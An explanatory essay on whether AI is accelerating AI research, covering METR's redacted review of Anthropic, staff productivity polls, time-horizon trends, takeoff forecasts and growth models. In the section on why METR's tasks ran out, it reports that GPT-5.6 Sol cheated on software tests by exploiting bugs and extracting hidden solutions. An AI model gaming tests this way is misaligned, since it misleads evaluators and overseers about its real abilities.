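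A one-time jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting acceleration with only a year of data. If the index normally gains 10 points a year and one large run adds another 9, progress that year looks 1.9 times as fast as usual, but the next year's gain falls back to 10. If Anthropic's scores keep rising at the new rate after several more models, Ord's explanation will become much less likely.

METR also found a lower acceleration, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. The figure may be lower because the historical data understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. According to Rodriguez, METR also says that the company may have been catching up. In that case, Anthropic's unusually fast improvement would not show that AI research in general had sped up.

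The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic let it publish, but not the main reason for its conclusion. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked some of the argument against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. His check supports the trend in the scores but can't show what caused it.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

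METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this judgement very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast and the contributions simply add up, then:

- extra progress = 2 − 1 = 1 year's worth per year
- AI's share = 80% of 1 = 0.8
- progress without AI's help = 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 times the old rate

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez says they can't explain why it lasted. She also points out that it began in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. That timing is weaker evidence for AI's role than it seems, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. METR claims that AI became the main cause later.

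Staff gave METR a plausible account of how this happens. One said that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A researcher who used to have time for one of those ideas can now try all ten, if there is enough computing power to run the experiments. The people METR interviewed described AI mostly as an assistant. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

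METR found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got new information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Economic models address whether faster research would keep speeding itself up.

The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it concentrates on tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast. But AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not accelerated much while it has helped to solve famous open problems. An index can therefore also miss improvements in real ability, especially once models get nearly every question right on its benchmarks.

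The largest weakness of this evidence is that readers can't check most of it. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure which was right. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was protecting commercial secrets and didn't want to give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

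Those may be good reasons for secrecy, but the 80% figure remains the judgement of a small team. That judgement is worth more than a company's statement about itself because METR is independent and had unusual access. It is also slightly more credible because, according to thezvi, the team had not expected to find a large acceleration.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a practical reason to measure how fast its research progresses. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic makes two years of progress in one, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.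 Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in a private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

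The uncertainty in the estimate is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so "less than two" was misleading. After reviewing both versions, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

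On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the statement to investors was about the direction of the company's research.

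Zinner explains that Anthropic might base a decision on expectations because benchmark scores show progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But the filing doesn't reveal which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. As evidence about superintelligence, Anthropic's announcement is therefore a forecast by a well-informed company with a financial interest in the subject.

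McCandlish said in November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. At the end of that month, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### What the companies count

Companies also publish simpler measures of how much AI contributes to their work. Most of Anthropic's figures come from its June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*. Tom's Hardware notes that those figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

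| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Level of 2021–2025 | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| Claude's success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up that Claude achieved in a test of making training code faster | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
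| Staff's estimate of their own productivity with AI | About 6 times, with Claude Mythos 5 | About 12 times, October 2026 |

All of these figures rose quickly, but none directly measures how fast research advances. Anthropic itself says that eight times as much code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. AI may write longer programs than a person would for the same job. The test of training code measures improvement over the code the model started with, so the gains can be enormous if that code was badly written. The code a leading company actually uses has less room for improvement.

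The share of work that Claude leads is closer to what an intelligence explosion would require, but people still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share is also a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done. If Claude takes over a quarter of the tasks but they are the ones people finish quickest, the company saves much less than a quarter of its time.

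OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

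OpenAI has also proposed a measure of progress that depends less on staff opinion or a company's choice of benchmarks. In November it published data on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the next token is as uncertain for the model as a choice among ten equally likely ones. To compare results, companies would have to test their models on the same text and adjust for differences in how the models split text into tokens. Even then, a model can improve at predicting text without improving as much at research.

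### Twelvefold workers and twofold progress

The twelvefold productivity gain comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little thought, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A few very high answers can also raise an average substantially. Heavy users of an earlier model reported a median gain of twofold but a mean of more than threefold, according to a post quoted by wunan on LessWrong.

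Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that would mean. Taken literally, the company could give up AI without loss if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking as well as writing code. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

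Surveys elsewhere find smaller gains. In METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers surveyed in early 2026 gave median estimates that AI made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR (2026) suggests this may be because they knew how often people overrate AI's help. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

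Even honest and accurate answers would not translate directly into research progress. The following calculation uses invented assumptions to show how a large gain can shrink. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of the job and no faster at the rest:

- 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) = 1.85 times as much work per person

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't supply. If better algorithms arrive in proportion to the square root of the work done:

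- √1.85 = 1.36 times as much progress in algorithms

Finally, models also improve because companies train them on more computing power. If that accounts for half of all progress, roughly as the growth rates used by Genewein and colleagues imply, and it grows no faster than before:

- 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.36 = 1.18 times as much progress overall

A twelvefold productivity gain on half of a researcher's job therefore speeds up progress by less than a fifth. If the researcher were 12 times as productive at everything, the same formula would give 2.2 times as much progress. To double progress, researchers would have to do nine times as much work.

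METR's result is therefore surprising. METR itself thought a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something else, because research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power. AI may really have multiplied the work that Anthropic's researchers do. It could also help in a way that isn't included in the formula, by choosing better experiments and so wasting less computing power. Or the index may overstate how much the models have improved. The published evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

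### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps people without relying on their own estimates. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

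This trial is better evidence about the accuracy of self-reports than about current AI. It tested tools from early 2025, and the programmers knew their own projects so well that AI could add little. In a follow-up with newer tools, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited programmers took about 4% less. Both results were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

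By then the trial design had stopped working, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for part of a study (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Some held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. If AI saves the most time on those tasks, a trial without them will underestimate its benefit.

A programmer may also now start three AI agents on three tasks and check on them in turn, so it is unclear how many minutes each task took. METR believes that AI's benefit to programmers has grown, but can no longer measure that benefit reliably with this method. Bowley adds that the trials covered individuals working on single tasks in open-source projects. Most professional programmers work in teams, where a change may have to wait for someone else to review it.

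### Work that outsiders can judge

Another way to measure AI's effect is to count how much finished software programmers release and how much of it people download. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but raised software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

One would expect that pattern if writing code was only one of several slow steps. Someone also has to decide what a new version should do, test it and fix what goes wrong. But releases are also an imperfect measure, since a project may put more improvements into each one.

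The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do whole jobs, using projects that freelancers completed for pay in fields such as design, architecture and video. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's version in place of the professional's. When the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which showed that systems with very high benchmark scores could still fail at almost all of the paid work they tried. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the figure is a starting point for measuring progress but a poor guide to what AI can do today.

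In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran a similar test on AI research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research papers that had not yet come out, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering and produced two papers, but the researchers behind the original papers judged them and rejected both. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result.

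Two papers are too few to estimate how often AI would succeed, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else tries to answer their research question. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. An agent that can build and run any experiment can make a company much faster by helping researchers who know which experiments are worth running, even if it can't replace them. But as the engineering gets quicker, choosing experiments and judging their results take up a growing share of research time.

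## Extrapolating capability trends to superintelligence

Most forecasts that give a date for superintelligence extrapolate from a trend. Forecasters pick a measure that has risen for years, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, and estimate when it will reach a level they consider decisive. They disagree about how long the trend will continue and what AI could do once it reached that level.

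### How a time horizon is estimated

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. "Length" means how long a skilled person needs, and AI is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt most of the tasks. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, and relies on estimates for the rest.
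2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, so that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give a β of about 0.58, and the curve predicts a 28% chance of success on a task that takes a person 24 hours.

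The 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements, because h and β determine the whole curve. METR (2026) points out that improving on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the fitted curve.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
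| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval: 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours (interval: 8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on newer tasks |

The first five values are from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the sixth is METR's own.

### Why the tasks ran out

METR can only measure a model's time horizon if some of its tasks are too hard for the model. By 2026, few tasks were hard enough. Only 5 of the 228 took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated by exploiting bugs and extracting hidden solutions. METR estimated its horizon at either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, and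 trusted neither figure.

The measurement was already fragile. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. AI companies also train their models on similar programming and security problems. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026).

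On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of tasks, which includes much longer and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

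### From 16 hours to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours:

- 2,000 ÷ 16 = 125, or about seven doublings
- 7 × 89 days = 1.7 years
- 7 × 4 months = 2.3 years
- 7 × 196 days = 3.8 years

The 89-day doubling time is METR's estimate for models since 2024, and 196 days is its estimate for the whole series since 2019. Repeating the calculation from both ends of the interval gives:

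| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Years at 89 days each | Years at 4 months each | Years at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 7.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 55 hours | 5.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Counting from April 2026, AI would reach a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) between mid-2027 and mid-2030. The date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. The upper end of the interval for the starting horizon is more than six times the lower end, but at the fastest pace this changes the date by only eight months. GPT-6 Astra's result fits the middle of the range, since at 3.6 months per doubling, going from 40 hours to 2,000 would take 20 months, until about May 2028.

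A model with that horizon could succeed half the time at a self-contained software project that would take a newly hired professional a year. It would still fall far below DeepMind's bar for superintelligence. Ten thousand experts working for ten years would work 200 million hours, which is only 17 more doublings, but the measure can't be extended that far. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. It would also be hard to find people to time on a task that takes a whole career.

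### Half the time, on tidy tasks

One objection is that a system that fails half the time is of little use when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes nine doublings, or three years at four months each, instead of the 2.3 years projected from the 50% horizon. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so requiring higher reliability mostly delays the date. But readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noticed that the 80% horizon had lately been growing more slowly, and some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% values.

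The delay could be much longer for work that needs near-perfect reliability. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds. This estimate is unreliable because, according to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. METR rated how "messy" its original tasks were on a 16-point scale, and the longer ones averaged 3.2, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. None scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Real work often depends on earlier conversations, other people and changing goals.

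In OpenAI's records of its own research for October 2026, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents' 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is therefore roughly three hours or less on this work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

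In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology author Ramez Naam finds a similar gap at 80% success. After raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times higher.

Part of this gap exists because METR times people who are new to each task. An expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster, and could finish a "two-hour" task in METR's set in as little as 12 minutes.

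A constant gap would only postpone the dates. Naam accepts that even a hundredfold difference is just seven doublings, but he argues that AI is also improving more slowly at real work. OpenAI's figures only partly support him. In March, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, they completed a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the length of task they could complete at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. But Naam calculates that the length of task they could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected. AI's ability to complete long tasks some of the time may be improving faster than its reliability on short ones.

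METR's new tasks test judgement more directly. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are small, but they involve the kind of judgement researchers need to choose what to work on. Companies can't easily train models for it because a computer can't immediately check whether a research direction was a good choice.

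### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any single set of tasks. It works somewhat like an Elo rating in chess, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Models that took both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one make it possible to put all the results on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a formula of this kind for mathematics:

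chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty.
- a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones.

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. On the arbitrary scale used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The formula also shows why benchmarks stop being informative. If a is 0.2, a model 10 points above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering it correctly, and one 20 points above has a 98% chance. Another 10 points would add less than two percentage points, a gain that errors in the answer key can easily hide.

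*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the leading ECI score was rising by about 15 points a year in August 2026. Naam reports that the 80% time horizon has doubled with roughly every five-point rise in ECI. Together, these rates imply a doubling about every four months. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both rely heavily on programming.

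In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It then checked how well each curve predicted later results from earlier ones, mainly up to six months ahead. Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML.

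The best fit for those three used one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This suggests that progress sped up because companies changed how they trained and ran models, which is different from AI improving itself in a loop. But several curves that keep getting steeper fit nearly as well. Curves that are close together over six months can be far apart after three years, so we can't tell from this test which one to extend to superintelligence.

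WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused on training for such conditions. That may be why progress on it didn't accelerate, though there were also fewer early results to compare.

AI scores on some of the hardest benchmarks have risen sharply within months. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported that month. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, says that people can solve all of them. The best AI score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30% in July and 62.7% in September.

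On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory of a game. Changing the software raised the score by more than the previous six weeks of new models had. Both benchmarks show how quickly AI can reach the ceiling of a test designed to be just beyond its abilities.

### Tenfold growth in effective compute

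Effective compute has no such ceiling. DeepMind's researchers multiply three factors to get tenfold growth a year, but the evidence for some is stronger than for others. Hardware has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while spending has grown 2.5-fold a year for only one decade. The third factor, a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, is based partly on how much less computing it now takes to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012.

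Genewein and colleagues warn that errors in the three factors multiply. One newer estimate puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would make effective compute grow 22.5-fold a year. After ten years, effective compute would be about 3,000 times higher than if it had grown tenfold a year.

Spending is the factor most likely to slow down:

- 2.5^10 = about 9,500
- $10 billion a year × 9,500 = $95 trillion a year

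After a decade of such growth, a company that spends $10 billion a year on computers today would be spending most of what the world economy now produces. If spending stayed flat, the other two factors would give 4.5-fold growth a year, or a 3.4-million-fold increase over the decade rather than a 10-billion-fold one.

Even an accurate forecast of effective compute wouldn't be enough to predict what AI could do with it. If each equal gain in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, as Thorstad's examples suggest, exponential growth in effective compute produces only steady progress. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential too. Genewein and colleagues say that no definitive answer is possible. Larger models may also use up much of the extra computing power, leaving less for running more copies.

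### The rungs above human level

*AI 2027* connects today's trends to superintelligence through four successive milestones. Its *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the first, the superhuman coder, will arrive, partly by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons. A companion forecast on takeoff speed estimates how many times faster algorithms would improve at each milestone than with human researchers alone. The last column converts these multipliers into time.

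| Milestone | Ability | Speed-up | Time for a year of human-only progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best engineer's coding tasks 30 times as fast | 5 times | 73 days |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also matches the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments | 25 times | 15 days |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far better than the best human at AI research | 250 times | 1.5 days |
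| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | 4.4 hours |

These speed-ups are the forecasters' judgements about systems that didn't exist. Trials and company records can test the first speed-up, because programmers already use AI. The last two have no comparable evidence.

The group's later AI Futures Model makes explicit one of the necessary assumptions, which concerns "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments that turn out to be worth running. The August 2026 version assumes that a top researcher at an AI company has about four times the taste of a typical one, and that the same pattern continues beyond the human range. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the typical one, an AI nine standard deviations above would have 4^3, or 64, times the typical researcher's taste.

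Nobody has observed a researcher like that, so no data support the figure of 64. Chess programs kept improving after they surpassed the best human players, which is a reason not to assume that research taste stops at the human maximum. But research may have less room for improvement than chess. If a top researcher already picks the best experiment half the time, perfect choices would only double that rate.

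Speed-ups of 250 or 2,000 times also leave little time for training. A company may find a better algorithm within hours, but it still has to train a new model to benefit from it. When Lifland and colleagues added this step to their forecasting model in August, the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs fell.

### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts on 10 November because METR had found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly due to AI. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

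They calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Dividing METR's twofold pace by the 1.2-fold pace without AI's help gives nearly the same number. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. They checked the new forecast with several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
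|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent gains in research taste, continued at the same pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

These methods are less independent of one another than the table suggests, because most of them rely on METR's heavily redacted report, Anthropic's own figures, or both. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates would move later. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

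A simpler calculation in the August update shows how sensitive such dates are. It concerns the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. The forecasters assume that uplift minus 1, the extra work that AI makes possible, doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2:

- (20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, or 4.2 doublings
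- 4.2 × 5 months = 21 months, or May 2028

Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold uplift in April. Starting from that estimate brings the date forward to September 2027, while starting from 1.04, the lowest estimate from METR's follow-up trial, moves it to spring 2030.

Other people who find the evidence alarming are more cautious about timing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely. Even most of those who fear an AI catastrophe think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

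### How earlier forecasts did

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. While the group was writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that other members expected it later still, and suggests reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

In December 2025, the group's new model forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this to the group becoming less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article in the Japanese trade press, gives the new model's central dates.

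| Forecast made | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder (model) | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence (model) | July 2034 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder (Halstead) | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder (Lifland) | January 2030 |
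| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all) | 2027 |

The last change is larger than it looks because the milestones differ, and a superhuman AI researcher has to do everything an automated coder does and more. According to Zvi, Lifland's own median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. An early assessment by the *AI 2027* team put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but Second Thoughts pointed out that the uplift from AI was only 17% of what the team had predicted. The overall figure was higher mostly because of benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By August 2026 the team put the pace at 70% to 90%. The scenario also predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this task length was more than 100 times too long for real research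 work.

Other forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was closer to 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate compounds to about a fourfold gain and the actual rate to about a 240-fold gain.

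A forecast based on data up to April 2026 predicted that models' time horizon on tasks they solve without writing out their reasoning would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, but this estimate is rough because the model solved so many of the tasks.

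*METR Time Horizons* incorrectly predicted that horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027. It also suggested that AI would probably double the pace of research once horizons reached about six months, but METR found roughly that doubling at Anthropic when horizons were closer to a week. Either AI speeds up research well before it can work alone for months, or METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high. In both cases, forecasts of when AI will reach a given horizon are a poor guide to when it will transform research.

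The forecasters' ranges have been more useful than their central dates. In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

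## Economic models of an intelligence explosion and of explosive growth

Trend lines show how fast AI has improved, but not whether AI that improves itself would keep speeding up. I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Economists have since turned his claim into an equation with a threshold, above which each improvement arrives sooner than the last and below which each one takes longer.

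### The growth equation

The equation comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Leaving out constants, it is:

increase in A per year = A^φ × L^λ

- A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI algorithms.
- L is research effort.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
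- φ (phi) is how existing technology affects further progress. It is positive if past discoveries make the next ones easier, and negative if they have used up the easy ones.

While people do the research, L depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Once AI does it, better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, so L rises with A. If the two rise in proportion, A can replace L:

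- increase in A per year = A^φ × A^λ = A^(φ + λ)
- growth rate = A^(φ + λ) ÷ A = A^(φ + λ − 1)

If φ + λ is more than 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves, and progress feeds on itself. If it is less than 1, the growth rate falls. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − φ − λ) times as long as the one before. In this table λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year:

| φ | φ + λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | Eleventh doubling |
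|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | The same | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | 4 years |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years, which no real technology can achieve. Genewein and colleagues expect practical limits to bend such a curve into an S shape, but nobody knows how soon that would happen.

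Returns could also diminish much faster than in the last row. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers whether designing machines might be like playing chess, where huge increases in computing bring modest gains. If a machine's rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence increases just slightly faster than linearly, even though it never stops improving itself.

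Being below the threshold doesn't mean that progress would be slow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from a research nonprofit, argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. Suppose research effort jumps a thousandfold, with the values in the last row:

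- 1,000^0.6 = 63 times the old pace
- the pace then falls in proportion to A^0.2
- 63^5 = 1 billion, so A must grow a billionfold before the pace is back to normal

Progress in this example slows from the first day but is still far faster than anything people have seen. The example assumes that the company has enough computers to test so many ideas, and that algorithms can become a billion times more efficient.

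### How quickly research gets harder

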